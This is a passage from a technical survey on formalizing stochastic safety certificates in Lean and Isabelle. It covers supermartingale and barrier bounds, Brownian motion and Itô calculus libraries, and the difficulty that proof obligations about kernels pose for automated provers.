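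9.5(m + w)² − 50w² = −40.5(w − 19m/81)² + 9.5m²/0.81.

The last term equals 9.5x², which gives back V(x). The rest is a Gaussian integral, and comparing it with the integral of exp(−50w²) gives the factor √(50/40.5) = 1/0.9. The expected value of V therefore grows by exactly 1/0.9 per step. The process (1/0.9)^(N−n)·V(xₙ) is a supermartingale that starts at (1/0.9)^N, and Ville's inequality bounds the risk over ten steps by

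(1/0.9)¹⁰/exp(9.5) ≈ 0.00021.

### What the tighter bound costs

The proof with x² needs one line of algebra, while the one with exp(9.5x²) needs a Gaussian integral and a proof that it is finite. Omitting the finiteness proof in Lean could lead to an unjustified bound, because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to the integral of a real-valued function that is not integrable. With exp(60x²), the true expected value after one step is infinite, but Lean would accept a proof that the integral is at most V(x), because it treats the integral as 0. Ville's inequality would then appear to bound the risk by exp(−60). Mathlib prevents this by making integrability part of the definition of a supermartingale and a hypothesis of `condExp_traj`. Anyone who writes their own definition of a certificate has to include integrability themselves. Mathlib's separate integral for functions with values in [0, ∞] avoids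 this problem, because it gives ∞ and the inequality fails.

Certificates between these two also take more work as their bounds improve. For B = x⁴, the expected increase involves the fourth moment of w and is at most about 0.0020, which gives a bound of about 0.02. The bound falls to about 0.0105 for x⁸ but rises again for x¹⁰. With this additive argument, no even power of x gives a bound near 0.001.

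The tighter bound also requires stronger assumptions. The calculation with x² uses only the mean and variance of w, so the bound of 0.1 holds for any disturbance with mean 0 and variance 0.01, given the past. Suppose w is usually 0 but equals 1 or −1 with probability 0.005 each. Its variance is 0.01, and the tank becomes unsafe at the first nonzero disturbance, which happens within ten steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. No proof that uses only the mean and variance can give a bound below about 0.096. The bound of 0.00021 depends on the thin tails of the Gaussian distribution, and tails are the hardest part of a distribution to estimate from measurements.

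This is one reason engineers often choose quadratic certificates. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, compute a controller and a quadratic certificate together. They note that certificates of higher degree require higher moments of the disturbance, which is a disadvantage when engineers estimate those moments from historical data.

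Even 0.00021 overstates the risk. Because the tank model is linear, each xₙ is Gaussian, with variance at most about 0.046 during the ten steps. Adding up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step shows that the true risk is at most about 0.000008. This calculation fails once a neural network controls the heater, because xₙ is then no longer Gaussian, but a certificate can still work.

### Longer horizons

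The bound from exp(9.5x²) reaches 1 after about 90 steps, after which it is useless. The function exp(8x²) gives a better bound over long periods. Its expected increase per step is at most about 0.154 from any state, so the additive bound applies with c = 0.154 and λ = exp(8), about 2,981. The resulting bound is about 0.00085 for ten steps, which is still enough for the tank claim, and about 0.05 for 1,000 steps. Using this function also requires proving an upper bound on a difference of two exponentials over all x.

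No certificate can keep the bound below 1 forever, because from every safe state the tank has at least some fixed positive probability of becoming unsafe in the next step, so it eventually becomes unsafe with probability 1. Fochesato and colleagues therefore guarantee safety for all time only when the disturbance is bounded. If |w| never exceeded 0.1, a tank starting at 0 would satisfy |xₙ| ≤ 1 − 0.9ⁿ and always remain safe. The proof is by induction and uses no probability. The way the modeller describes very rare disturbances thus determines whether the tank is safe forever or certain to fail eventually.

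### Reaching a target safely

Many specifications also require the system to achieve something. A delivery robot, for example, should reach its destination without entering a forbidden area. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, prove such reach-avoid claims with a set I of permitted states and two functions V₀ and V₁ that are never negative:

- From every state in I, the expected value of V₀ does not increase.
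- Outside I, V₀ is at least 1.
- From every state in I that is not in the target, the expected value of V₁ falls by at least some fixed ε > 0.

By Ville's inequality, the first two conditions imply that the probability of ever leaving I is at most V₀(x₀). The third condition prevents the system from staying in I forever without reaching the target, because V₁ would then have to fall below zero. The system therefore reaches the target without leaving I with probability at least 1 − V₀(x₀).

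Abate and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk on the whole numbers that moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49. The target is 0, where the walk stops. Starting from 10, the true probability of reaching 0 is (49/51)¹⁰, about 0.6703. Their certificate takes I to be the numbers below some limit y, V₁ = y − x, and

V₀ = (1 − (49/51)ˣ)/(1 − (49/51)ʸ).

The walk drifts upwards, away from the target at 0, so V₁ falls by 0.02 per step on average. V₁ is only needed to show that the walk cannot stay between 0 and y forever, so if the walk never reaches y, it must reach 0. The certificate gives lower bounds on the probability of reaching 0 of about 0.62 for y = 50, 0.66 for y = 100 and 0.6702 for y = 200.

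The walk also shows why exact certificates may not exist. Letting y go to infinity turns V₀ into 1 − (49/51)ˣ, the true probability. This function never reaches 1, so it violates the second condition if any state lies outside I. If every state lies in I, y − x no longer works as V₁, because no y exceeds every state.

### When a certificate must exist

Abate and colleagues also prove completeness theorems, which they call converse theorems, for specifications where adding or removing finitely many steps at the start of a run does not affect whether the run satisfies them, such as "the system visits the charging station infinitely often". Many other specifications can be put in this form by changing the model. For instance, "the robot reaches its destination at least once" becomes "the robot is at its destination infinitely often" if the model is changed so that the robot stays there after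 arriving.

For any such specification and any ε > 0, there is a set I with two properties. A system that never leaves I satisfies the specification with probability 1, and the probability of never leaving I is within ε of the probability of satisfying the specification. If there are finitely many states, the two probabilities can be exactly equal.

The proof uses p(x), the probability of satisfying the specification from state x. By Lévy's 0-1 law, with probability 1, p(xₙ) tends to 1 in histories that satisfy the specification and to 0 in the others. Let I be the set of states where p is above a small threshold. If a history stays in I, p(xₙ) cannot tend to 0, so the history satisfies the specification with probability 1. Lowering the threshold makes it less likely that a history leaves I but still satisfies the specification.

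The matching V₀(x) is the probability of leaving I from x. Engineers would usually need the certificate because they cannot compute that probability, so the theorem does not tell them how to find one. It does show that a search fails only if the claim is false, the claim is too close to the limit, or the search covered too few functions. The theorem covers only I and V₀. Whether a suitable V₁ also exists depends on the rule for the part of the claim that must hold with probability 1.

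Abate and colleagues choose a polynomial's degree and use an SMT solver to find its coefficients. In one example, a random walk starts at 50 and has to reach 100 before falling below 10. Each increase in degree from 2 to 5 tightens the bound but makes the solver's problem harder.

### Controllers and unknown parameters

When a system has a controller, its kernel also depends on the chosen action, and the system is a Markov decision process (MDP). Under a fixed policy, it is an ordinary random system, so the theorems above apply. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, add parameters whose values are not known exactly, such as a failure rate, and require the bound to hold for every possible value. They treat the parameters as part of the state that never changes, so any existing type of certificate can be used and may depend on the parameters.

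Suppose the tank follows the rule x′ = kx + w, where k is fixed but unknown, between 0.1 and 0.9. The certificate exp(9.5x²) bounds the risk by 0.00021 for every k in this range. The parametric certificate exp(50(1 − k²)x²) grows by a factor of 1/k per step. The two certificates are identical at k = 0.9, but the parametric one gives a much lower bound at k = 0.5, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Mallik and Žikelić distinguish claims that some policy is safe from claims that every policy is safe. A proof that every policy is safe would cover an AI system whose policy nobody has analysed, as long as its actions stay within the modelled set. For claims that some policy is safe, a good policy may exist for each parameter value, but choosing one for each value does not necessarily produce a measurable rule. Their definition therefore requires a single rule that is measurable in both the parameter and the state.

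### What Mathlib contains

Mathlib has nearly all the general theory for the tank proof.

| Result | Status in Mathlib | Use in safety proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Markov kernels and their compositions | Present | Stating the model |
| Probability measure on infinite histories | Present | Stating the safety claim |
| Conditional expectation as a kernel integral | Present | Turning a one-step inequality into a supermartingale |
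| Optional stopping | Present for submartingales and bounded stopping times | Proving Ville's inequality |
| Doob's maximal inequality | Present for non-negative submartingales | Some certificates, including exp(9.5x²) |
| Ville's inequality | Absent from the optional stopping file in December 2025 | Certificates in general |
| Martingale convergence | Present | Reach-avoid claims |

Most of Mathlib's martingale theory comes from *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (Ying and Degenne, 2022), which contributed about 9,200 lines. A submartingale is the opposite of a supermartingale, in that its expected next value is at least its current one. Mathlib's file *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)* also contains Doob's maximal inequality, by which a non-negative submartingale X has probability at most E[X_N]/a of reaching a level a > 0 by step N.

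For the tank, Doob's inequality gives the same bound of 0.00021 without Ville's inequality. The expected value of exp(9.5x²) grows by a factor of exactly 1/0.9 per step, so V(xₙ) is a submartingale, and its expected value after ten steps is (1/0.9)¹⁰. This argument depends on knowing the expected value exactly. If a neural network u controls the heater and we know only that |x + u(x)| ≤ 0.9|x|, then V may fall on average from some states and rise from others. In that case V(xₙ) is not a submartingale, and Doob's inequality does not apply. Certificate conditions normally give only upper bounds like this one, so a general library needs Ville's inequality.

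Another Mathlib file may contain Ville's inequality, or someone may have added it since December 2025. If Mathlib still lacks it, proving it should be a short exercise for a person or an automated prover. The proof negates the supermartingale to get a submartingale, then uses the optional stopping theorem for the main step. The bound for N steps is enough for claims with a fixed horizon.

A prover verifying a new discrete-time system would therefore spend most of its effort on the expected-value inequality. Separate libraries can help with parts of this work. StatsMLlib, a Lean package built on Mathlib, contains many bounds on how far random quantities deviate from their averages, including several for Gaussian variables, but its overview lists no results on martingales.

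### Isabelle, and a Lean proof about Q-learning

Isabelle has a similar range of discrete-time theory. Hölzl formalized the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem there in 2017. His version uses the same state space at every step because Isabelle's logic has no dependent types (types that can vary with a value, such as the time). This spared him much of Marion's trouble with types, but Marion considers his own kernels more practical for building a Markov chain from a starting distribution. *A Formalization of Martingales in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) includes tables that match results in Mathlib's basic martingale file with their Isabelle counterparts, and the Archive of Formal Proofs entry *Doob Convergence* adds the convergence theorem. The archive also has entries on Markov decision processes, including verified algorithms for solving them.

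*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning converge with probability 1. Q-learning estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state from experience, and temporal-difference learning estimates the value of states under a fixed policy. The proof allows the training data to come from a Markov chain, where each sample depends on the one before.

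The proof is based on the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which guarantees that non-negative almost supermartingales converge. The expected value of such a process may rise a little at each step, provided that the total of these rises is finite. Abate's catalogue of proof rules uses the same theorem to support certificates for complex specifications, such as "whenever a request arrives infinitely often, a response does too". Zhang's framework could therefore be useful for safety proofs unrelated to learning.

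Convergence is a weak safety guarantee because it describes the estimates after unlimited training, and a system can behave dangerously long before then. A bound on the error after a given number of steps would be more useful, and Zhang suggests that the framework could be extended to convergence rates.

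## Stochastic models in continuous time

The tank model records the temperature only at the measurements, so it counts no failure if the water overheats and cools down again between two of them. A model in continuous time does count this failure, which can raise the calculated probability of failure considerably. For Brownian motion, the standard model of a disturbance that acts at every moment, the probability of crossing a limit at some time up to T is exactly twice the probability of being above the limit at time T.

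### Brownian motion, Itô's formula and the generator

A Brownian motion W starts at 0 and has continuous paths. Its change over a time interval of length h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance h, and is independent of everything before the interval. A typical change is therefore about √h. In 0.0001 time units, W moves by about 0.01, an average speed of 100, and over shorter intervals the average speed is higher still. W has no derivative, so modellers cannot simply add its rate of change to ẋ = f(x). They write a stochastic differential equation instead:

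dx = f(x) dt + σ(x) dW.

This is shorthand for an integral equation in which x(t) equals x(0) plus the ordinary integral of f(x) up to time t plus the Itô integral of σ(x) with respect to W. The Itô integral is computed by cutting the time interval into short pieces, multiplying the change in W over each piece by the value of σ(x) at the start of the piece, adding up the products, and letting the pieces shrink. Using values from the start of each piece affects the result. The integral of W with respect to itself up to time T is (W(T)² − T)/2 with starting values and (W(T)² + T)/2 with end values. With starting values, each product has mean zero because the change in W is independent of the value it is multiplied by.

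The two answers differ by T because the squared changes of W add up to T in the limit. If we cut [0, T] into n equal pieces, the sum of the n squared changes has mean T and variance 2T²/n, so it converges to T. For a smooth path, the same sum converges to 0.

Itô's formula is the chain rule with this effect included. For a twice continuously differentiable function B,

dB(x) = (f(x)B′(x) + ½σ(x)²B″(x)) dt + σ(x)B′(x) dW.

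The expression in front of dt is LB(x), where L is the generator of the process. It gives the expected rate of change of B when the state is x. Without noise, it is the Lie derivative from the section on differential equations. Noise adds the term ½σ²B″, so a function that curves upwards, such as x², tends to rise even where f is zero.

Anyone who takes such an equation from an engineering text has to check which integral it assumes. Physical disturbances are smoother than Brownian motion. As smooth noise approaches Brownian motion, the solutions usually converge to those of the Stratonovich version, whose integral averages the values at the start and end of each time step. The Itô and Stratonovich versions agree when σ is constant, but for dx = 0.2x dW the Stratonovich version has an extra drift of 0.02x. A Lean proof about the Itô version would then be correct but would describe a system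 that grows more slowly than the real one.

### The barrier bound in continuous time

Let B be a function that is never negative and is at least λ > 0 on unsafe states. Suppose LB ≤ c at every safe state, for some c ≥ 0. Then a system that starts at x₀ reaches an unsafe state by time T with probability at most

(B(x₀) + cT)/λ.

This is the discrete bound with the number of steps replaced by time. The proof is also similar:

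1. Let τ be the first time at which the state is unsafe, or T if this has not happened by then.
2. Let M(t) = B(x(t)) + c(T − t), the counterpart of the discrete process Mₙ, and stop M at τ.
3. By Itô's formula, M changes at the rate LB − c, which is at most zero before τ, plus a stochastic integral. If that integral adds nothing on average, M is a supermartingale.
4. M starts at B(x₀) + cT and is at least λ if the system becomes unsafe, so the argument behind Ville's inequality gives the bound.

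As an example, suppose the deviation of a temperature from its target follows

dx = −x dt + 0.2 dW,

starting at 0, and states with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. Take B = x², so B′ = 2x, B″ = 2 and λ = 1. The generator gives LB = −2x² + ½ × 0.04 × 2 = 0.04 − 2x², which is at most 0.04. For T = 2, the bound is (0 + 0.04 × 2)/1 = 0.08.

The true risk is much lower, because this calculation drops the cooling term −2x². The bound would be the same for dx = 0.2 dW, which has no cooling and a true risk of about 0.0008. The function V = exp(25x²) accounts for the cooling. Here V′ = 50xV and V″ = (50 + 2500x²)V, so the x² terms in LV cancel, leaving LV = V. The process e^(T−t)·V(x(t)) then starts at e² and is at least e²⁵ whenever the state is unsafe, so the bound is e^(−23), or about one in ten billion.

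The derivation relies on several unstated facts, each of which must be a theorem in Lean. Brownian motion must exist, and so must a solution with continuous paths. Itô's formula must apply to that solution and to B, the time τ must be a stopping time, and M must be a true supermartingale.

### The construction of Brownian motion

Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025), in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, construct the process in a package called BrownianMotion, which builds on Mathlib. Their definition requires that paths are continuous with probability 1 and that the values at any times t₁, …, tₙ are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and covariances min(tᵢ, tⱼ). The construction has three parts:

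1. For each finite set of times, there is a Gaussian distribution with these covariances. This requires that no weighted sum of the values has negative variance. One way to see it is that min(s, t) is the length of the overlap between the intervals [0, s] and [0, t].
2. These distributions are consistent, since removing a time from a set gives the distribution for the smaller set. The Kolmogorov extension theorem then produces one probability measure on all functions of time.
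3. The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem replaces the resulting process X with one that has continuous paths. It requires a bound E|X(t) − X(s)|^p ≤ M·|t − s|^q with q > 1. For Brownian motion, the fourth moment is 3(t − s)², so p = 4 and q = 2 will do.

A safety proof needs the third part. In the measure from the second part, every event depends on at most countably many times, so "the temperature stays below 1 for the whole hour" is not assigned a probability. Knowing the distribution at each time also does not settle whether a process stays safe. For example, if we add a spike to 5 at one uniformly random moment to a process that is always safe, the new process equals the old one with probability 1 at any fixed time, yet it is certain to become unsafe.

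Degenne and colleagues also prove that Brownian motion starts afresh after any fixed time. They left for later the strong Markov property, which extends this result to random stopping times, and the proof that Brownian motion is a martingale. In December 2025, they were still moving the code into Mathlib. In Isabelle, others had formalized both named theorems, and a construction of Brownian motion appeared to be in progress.

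The package's second part is about stochastic integrals. In July 2025, *Second phase of the project* (Degenne, 2025) proposed Itô's formula as the next goal. For the first part, Degenne had prepared a plan of about 40 pages over three weeks, breaking the argument into lemmas and writing many of the Lean statements. Volunteers then proved everything in another three weeks. He did not want to write another such plan, so the second part started from a rough outline, and contributors added the details. The discussion soon revealed gaps in the basic theory. For example, Mathlib had Doob's maximal inequality only for discrete time and had no integral with respect to a signed measure.

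### Coelho's Itô calculus

Before the project reached that goal, Coelho, an independent researcher, built an Itô integral on top of its package. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) describes the library, MathFin, which has about 158,000 lines of Lean. Coelho used Claude Code throughout as an authoring assistant. The BrownianMotion package still contained some unfinished proofs in November 2026, but an automatic check shows that none of MathFin's main results depends on them.

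The library first defines the integral for integrands H that change value only finitely often. For these, the mean square of the integral equals the expected value of ∫ H² dt. This equality, the Itô isometry, allows the definition to extend to every predictable integrand for which this expected value is finite. An integrand is predictable, roughly, if the past determines its current value.

For a function f of Brownian motion alone, the proof of Itô's formula starts by cutting [0, T] into n pieces and applying a second-order Taylor expansion to each. The first-order terms converge to the Itô integral of f′(W), and the second-order terms converge to ½∫ f″(W) dt, because the squared changes of W add up to elapsed time. If f‴ is bounded, the mean square of the total remainder is at most a constant divided by n, so the remainder tends to zero as n grows.

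In June 2026, this argument gave a formula on a bounded interval [0, T] for functions with three derivatives, all of them bounded. That excluded x², whose derivative 2x is unbounded, and therefore the simplest barrier certificate. By November, Coelho had three more general versions:

- For a function f(t, x) of time and Brownian motion, the formula holds as an equation between square-integrable random variables if the partial derivatives up to f_tt, f_tx and f_xxx grow at most like e^(k|x|) for some k.
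- For any twice continuously differentiable function of Brownian motion, with no limit on growth, f(W) minus its accumulated drift is a continuous local martingale, a weaker property than being a martingale.
- The third version covers processes of the form x(t) = x₀ + ∫ b ds + ∫ σ dW, where x₀ is a fixed number. At each time, b and σ may depend only on the past, and all their paths must be continuous, but they need not be bounded. The formula then holds for every twice continuously differentiable f, with probability 1, at all times up to T at once.

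The temperature example needs the third version, because x depends on the whole history of W. Its coefficients, −x and 0.2, meet the conditions, so the formula applies to x² and exp(25x²).

### Existence of solutions

As before, a safety claim about a stochastic differential equation can be empty because the equation has no solution. The usual existence theorem assumes that f and σ are Lipschitz. Its proof resembles that of Picard–Lindelöf, starting from any process x and repeatedly replacing x with x₀ + ∫ f(x) ds + ∫ σ(x) dW. In MathFin, this iteration yields exactly one solution on every time horizon, with distances between processes measured by mean squares.

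However, this solution is not specific enough for a safety proof, because two processes count as the same if their mean-square distance is zero, and adding a spike at a single random moment does not change that distance. According to the *formal-mathfin* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the solution is not a process with continuous paths, and pathwise uniqueness is unproved. Coelho obtains actual paths only if T·K + √T·K′ < 1, where K and K′ are the Lipschitz constants of f and σ. In the example, K = 1 and K′ = 0, so T must be below 1, but the safety claim runs to T = 2.

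In this case there is a way around the problem. Because σ is constant, the difference y = x − 0.2W satisfies ẏ = −y − 0.2W(t), an ordinary differential equation for each path of W. Solving it gives

x(t) = 0.2·(W(t) − ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) W(s) ds),

and a prover can define x by this formula and verify the equation directly. The same substitution works for any Lipschitz f as long as σ is constant, although the prover then also has to show that x(t) is measurable and depends only on the past of W. For noise that varies with the state, such as sensor error that grows with temperature, someone would have to extend MathFin's theorem.

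The Lipschitz condition excludes many polynomial models, since x³ is not Lipschitz on the whole line. If the safe region is bounded, the prover can simply change f outside it to make f Lipschitz everywhere, because the claim concerns only what happens before the system leaves the region.

The idealized thermostat that heats at rate 1 below 0 and cools at rate 1 from 0 upwards has no solution starting from 0, but adding a disturbance 0.2 dW gives it one. The construction starts with x = 0.2W, which has no drift. Girsanov's theorem shows how to reweight the paths so that W plus an accumulated drift becomes a Brownian motion. With the right drift, x solves the thermostat equation under the new probabilities. Coelho proves Girsanov's theorem for bounded predictable drifts, which covers this case, so the existence lemma should be short. The barrier bound would need more work, because the thermostat's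 drift jumps and MathFin's version of Itô's formula assumes continuous coefficients.

### Stopping times and local martingales

A random time τ is a stopping time if, for every t, the path up to time t determines whether τ ≤ t. The first time a continuous path enters a closed set is a stopping time. The first time it enters an open set may not be, because a path that has just reached the boundary at time t may go in or turn back. General sets require the debut theorem and a condition on the filtration called right-continuity. Contributors to the BrownianMotion package were discussing both in November 2025 (Zulip Chat Archive, *Brownian motion*, 2025). A barrier proof needs neither if it stops the process when B reaches λ, because the states with B ≥ λ form a closed set that contains every unsafe state.

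The remaining step, from local martingale to supermartingale, is easy to overlook. A local martingale becomes a martingale when stopped at any of a sequence of stopping times that grow to infinity. The project's plan, *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*, calls such a sequence a localizing sequence. Without stopping, the average may still drift. Consider a Brownian motion in three-dimensional space that starts at distance 1 from the origin, and let B be −1 divided by its distance from the origin. The generator of B is zero everywhere except at the origin, which the process never reaches. The average of B nevertheless rises from −1 to about −0.68 after one time unit.

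This cannot happen to a process that is never negative. At each stopping time in the sequence, the expected value is at most the starting value, and by Fatou's lemma the same bound holds in the limit. Hence every non-negative local martingale is a supermartingale, including M in the barrier proof. Neither Coelho nor Reservoir lists this supermartingale lemma among MathFin's results, though the BrownianMotion package may contain it. If it is missing, proving it would be a suitable exercise for an automated prover.

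For B = x² in the temperature example, a prover can avoid stopping times and local martingales. The stochastic integral in M(t) = x(t)² + 0.04(2 − t) has integrand 0.4x, and it is a true martingale because x has a finite mean square. Since LB ≤ 0.04 at every state, safe or not, M is a supermartingale without any stopping. The prover can then apply the discrete version of Ville's inequality to M on a finite grid of times and refine the grid. Because paths are continuous, the bound of 0.08 extends to all times.

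This shortcut fails for exp(25x²), whose square has an infinite expected value from about t = 0.35 onward, so the proof of the much better bound has to use stopping or Fatou's lemma.

| Ingredient | Status in Lean | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of Brownian motion without continuous paths | Mathlib | November 2026 |
| Brownian motion with continuous paths | BrownianMotion package | November 2026 |
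| Itô integral; Itô's formula for one Brownian motion | MathFin | November 2026 |
| Solutions for Lipschitz coefficients | MathFin; continuous paths only over short times | November 2026 |
| Local martingales | BrownianMotion package | November 2026 |
| First entry into general sets | Under discussion for the BrownianMotion package | November 2025 |
| Non-negative local martingales are supermartingales | Not among MathFin's listed results | November 2026 |
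| Itô's formula for several Brownian motions | Assumed in MathFin, not proved | November 2026 |

The Mathlib entry rests on Coelho's summary of the library. Mathlib may have absorbed more of the BrownianMotion package than that summary mentions.

### Several dimensions

For a state x in n dimensions, the generator is LB = ∇B·f + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²B), where ∇²B is the matrix of second derivatives and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The general formula behind it is missing from MathFin, where the two-dimensional version is an assumption. Coelho does prove a product rule for two processes driven by the same Brownian motion:

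d(xy) = x dy + y dx + σ_x·σ_y dt,

where σ_x and σ_y are their noise coefficients.

The one-dimensional formula and the product rule are enough to handle any polynomial certificate, because the product rule can be applied repeatedly. Suppose, for example, that a random force acts on the damped spring, so that dx₁ = x₂ dt and dx₂ = (−x₁ − x₂) dt + 0.1 dW. One Brownian motion drives both variables, and the certificate B = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² contains only squares and a product, so the formula and the product rule give LB = −B + 0.01. On the unsafe disc around (2, 0), B is at least 1.125. A weight that starts at rest at the origin therefore enters the disc within 10 time units with probability at most 0.1/1.125, or about 0.09.

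It does not cover a drone in gusty wind, where independent disturbances act in different directions. Such a model needs Itô's formula for several Brownian motions, as do most realistic models of vehicles or power grids. The lack of this formula is probably the most important gap on the list for safety proofs, although the mathematics has been standard for decades.

### Partial differential equations

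Let p(t, x) be the probability that a stochastic system starting at x becomes unsafe within time t. Under suitable conditions, p solves the partial differential equation ∂p/∂t = Lp, with p = 1 at the edge of the unsafe set and p = 0 inside the safe region at t = 0. A barrier certificate avoids the need to solve this equation, since (B(x) + ct)/λ only has to satisfy an inequality. The proofs therefore need little of the theory of partial differential equations. In a related result, MathFin derives the Black–Scholes equation for option prices from the heat equation. According to Reservoir, that derivation involves no stochastic differential equation, so it does not provide the general link between expected values and partial differential equations.

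The other way is through models whose state is itself a function, such as the temperature profile u along a pipe bent into a ring. With random heating at every point, the profile might follow the stochastic heat equation

du = Δu dt + g(u) dW,

where Δu is the second derivative along the ring and the noise is independent from point to point. Han (2026), in *Weak uniqueness for the stochastic heat equation with nondegenerate diffusion*, proves that this equation has a solution and that all solutions from a given starting profile have the same probability distribution. The main theorem assumes that |g| lies between two positive constants and that g is Hölder continuous, meaning that |g(a) − g(b)| is at most a constant times |a − b|^β for some β > 0.

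Han reports a complete Lean proof, built on Mathlib, the BrownianMotion package and MathFin, that depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 helped develop the mathematical argument. The theorem is a new research result, and its formalization appeared with the paper. Lean's stochastic calculus can thus already support research, though MathFin lacks some textbook theorems. Han's code also includes reusable tools, such as Itô integrals and a version of Girsanov's theorem for infinitely many Brownian motions. The argument uses Itô's formula in several dimensions, so the code probably contains some version of it, but the paper does not list it among these tools.

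Without uniqueness, the model may not determine the probability of failure. If g(u) = |u|^γ with γ between 0 and 3/4, the noise vanishes where u = 0, and an earlier theorem that Han cites gives two solutions that start from the zero profile on the real line. One stays at zero forever and the other does not, so a claim about overheating could hold for only one of them.

Han's theorem does not bound any risk. The integral of u² along the ring, the natural analogue of x², does not work as a certificate, because the noise acts equally strongly on infinitely many spatial frequencies and adds to the integral at an infinite rate, so no finite c exists. A certificate would have to give less weight to the high frequencies, and proving a bound with it would require a version of Itô's formula for functions of a whole profile. For deterministic models such as fluid flow, neither MathFin nor the BrownianMotion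 package offers a general theory of partial differential equations, so engineers would have to find one in another Lean project or formalize the part they need.

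## How these lemmas differ from olympiad problems

Several gaps described in the previous sections, such as Ville's inequality, looked like suitable exercises for an automated prover. A prover's ability to do such exercises is usually judged by its score on competition problems, but proving a lemma about conditional expectation is a very different task from proving an olympiad inequality.

### An olympiad inequality and a lemma about kernels

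This is problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as it stands in miniF2F:

```lean
theorem imo_1983_p6 (a b c : ℝ) (h₀ : 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c)
    (h₁ : c < a + b) (h₂ : b < a + c) (h₃ : a < b + c) :
    0 ≤ a^2*b*(a - b) + b^2*c*(b - c) + c^2*a*(c - a)
```

The hypotheses make a, b and c the side lengths of a triangle, and the goal is to prove that the expression in the last line is never negative. The original problem also requires finding when the expression equals zero. miniF2F omits that part, as Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Goedel-Prover-V2*.

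A school pupil can understand the statement, but proving it takes a trick. One option is to notice that twice the expression equals

(b + c − a)(c + a − b)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(a + b − c)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(b + c − a)(a − b)².

The hypotheses make every unsquared bracket positive, so the sum cannot be negative. Once a prover has found these three products, it can pass them as hints to `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that proves the goal. The prover could not have found the identity by searching Mathlib.

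The second statement is a lemma that every proof with a discrete-time stochastic certificate needs:

```lean
theorem condExp_next_le {Ω S : Type*} [mΩ : MeasurableSpace Ω] [StandardBorelSpace Ω]
    [MeasurableSpace S] (μ : Measure Ω) [IsProbabilityMeasure μ]
    (ℱ : Filtration ℕ mΩ) (X : ℕ → Ω → S) (hX : ∀ n, Measurable (X n))
    (κ : Kernel S S) [IsMarkovKernel κ] (n : ℕ)
    (hκ : ∀ᵐ ω ∂μ, (condExpKernel μ (ℱ n) ω).map (X (n + 1)) = κ (X n ω))
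    (B : S → ℝ) (hB : Measurable B) (hint : Integrable (fun ω ↦ B (X (n + 1) ω)) μ)
    (c : ℝ) (hstep : ∀ x, ∫ y, B y ∂(κ x) ≤ B x + c) :
    μ[fun ω ↦ B (X (n + 1) ω) | ℱ n] ≤ᵐ[μ] fun ω ↦ B (X n ω) + c
```

Here ω is one possible history of the system, `X n ω` is its state at step n, and `ℱ n` is what is known by then. The hypothesis `hκ` makes κ the distribution of the next state given the past, and `hstep` is the certificate condition that one step of κ raises the expected value of B by at most c. The last line applies this bound to the conditional expectation of B along the process.

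A textbook would call this obvious. In Lean, the proof takes four steps:

1. Find the Mathlib lemma that turns the conditional expectation into an integral over histories. It requires `hint`.
2. Turn the integral over histories into an integral over next states. This requires the measurability of B and of the next state.
3. Use `hκ` to replace the distribution of the next state with κ, then apply `hstep`.
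4. Combine these facts, some of which hold only for almost every history.

None of this takes ingenuity, but a prover can still fail at any step. It might assume `hint` is unnecessary, although the lemma is false in Lean without it. Suppose the state never changes and is a whole number k ≥ 1 with probability proportional to 1/k², and let B(k) = −k. Then `hstep` holds with c = 0. But B has no finite expectation, so Mathlib sets both its integral and its conditional expectation to 0, and the conclusion becomes 0 ≤ −k, which is false.

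The phrase "almost every" is necessary because a conditional expectation is unique only up to a set of histories with probability zero. A prover therefore cannot pick one history and compute with it, and must show that the exceptions to all the facts it uses together have probability zero. A union of countably many probability-zero sets always has probability zero, but a union of uncountably many can cover every history, so an argument over discrete time steps does not carry over directly to continuous time.

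The square brackets in the statement mark type-class requirements, which Lean tries to satisfy automatically. For histories made of real numbers, Lean can infer that the space is standard Borel, a condition that excludes pathological spaces. If an engineer defines a new record type containing a temperature and a valve position, the search fails until someone supplies the measurable structure. This lemma also uses two measurable structures on Ω, one for all events and one for the events known by step n, but Lean's automatic search expects one per type. The prover must name the other explicitly and keep the two distinct.

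Provers fail in other ways on competition problems. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) counted the compiler errors of a small Kimina prover on miniF2F. In the most common error, at about 23%, `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, failed to find a proof. Another 16% were names that Lean did not recognize. The kernel lemma would probably produce fewer arithmetic failures and more invented lemma names and missing type-class facts. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes invented names and missing type-class facts in its list of seven error types.

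Searching a library can help a lot with this kind of lemma. *LAMP* reports that, on theorems from a field missing from Mathlib, specialized provers succeeded 1.1–8.9% of the time, while a general model with access to a purpose-built library succeeded 96.7% of the time.

### Certificate conditions that resemble olympiad algebra

Other proof obligations would not look out of place in a competition. For the damped spring, the certificate B = x² + xy + y² − 1 has to be positive on the unsafe disc of radius 1/2 around (2, 0), where x is the displacement and y the velocity:

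```lean
theorem positive_on_unsafe (x y : ℝ) (h : (x - 2)^2 + y^2 ≤ 1/4) :
    0 < x^2 + x*y + y^2 - 1
```

The proof is again an identity:

x² + xy + y² − 1 = [1/4 − (x − 2)² − y²] + 2(x + y/4 − 1)² + (15/8)(y + 4/15)² + 37/60.

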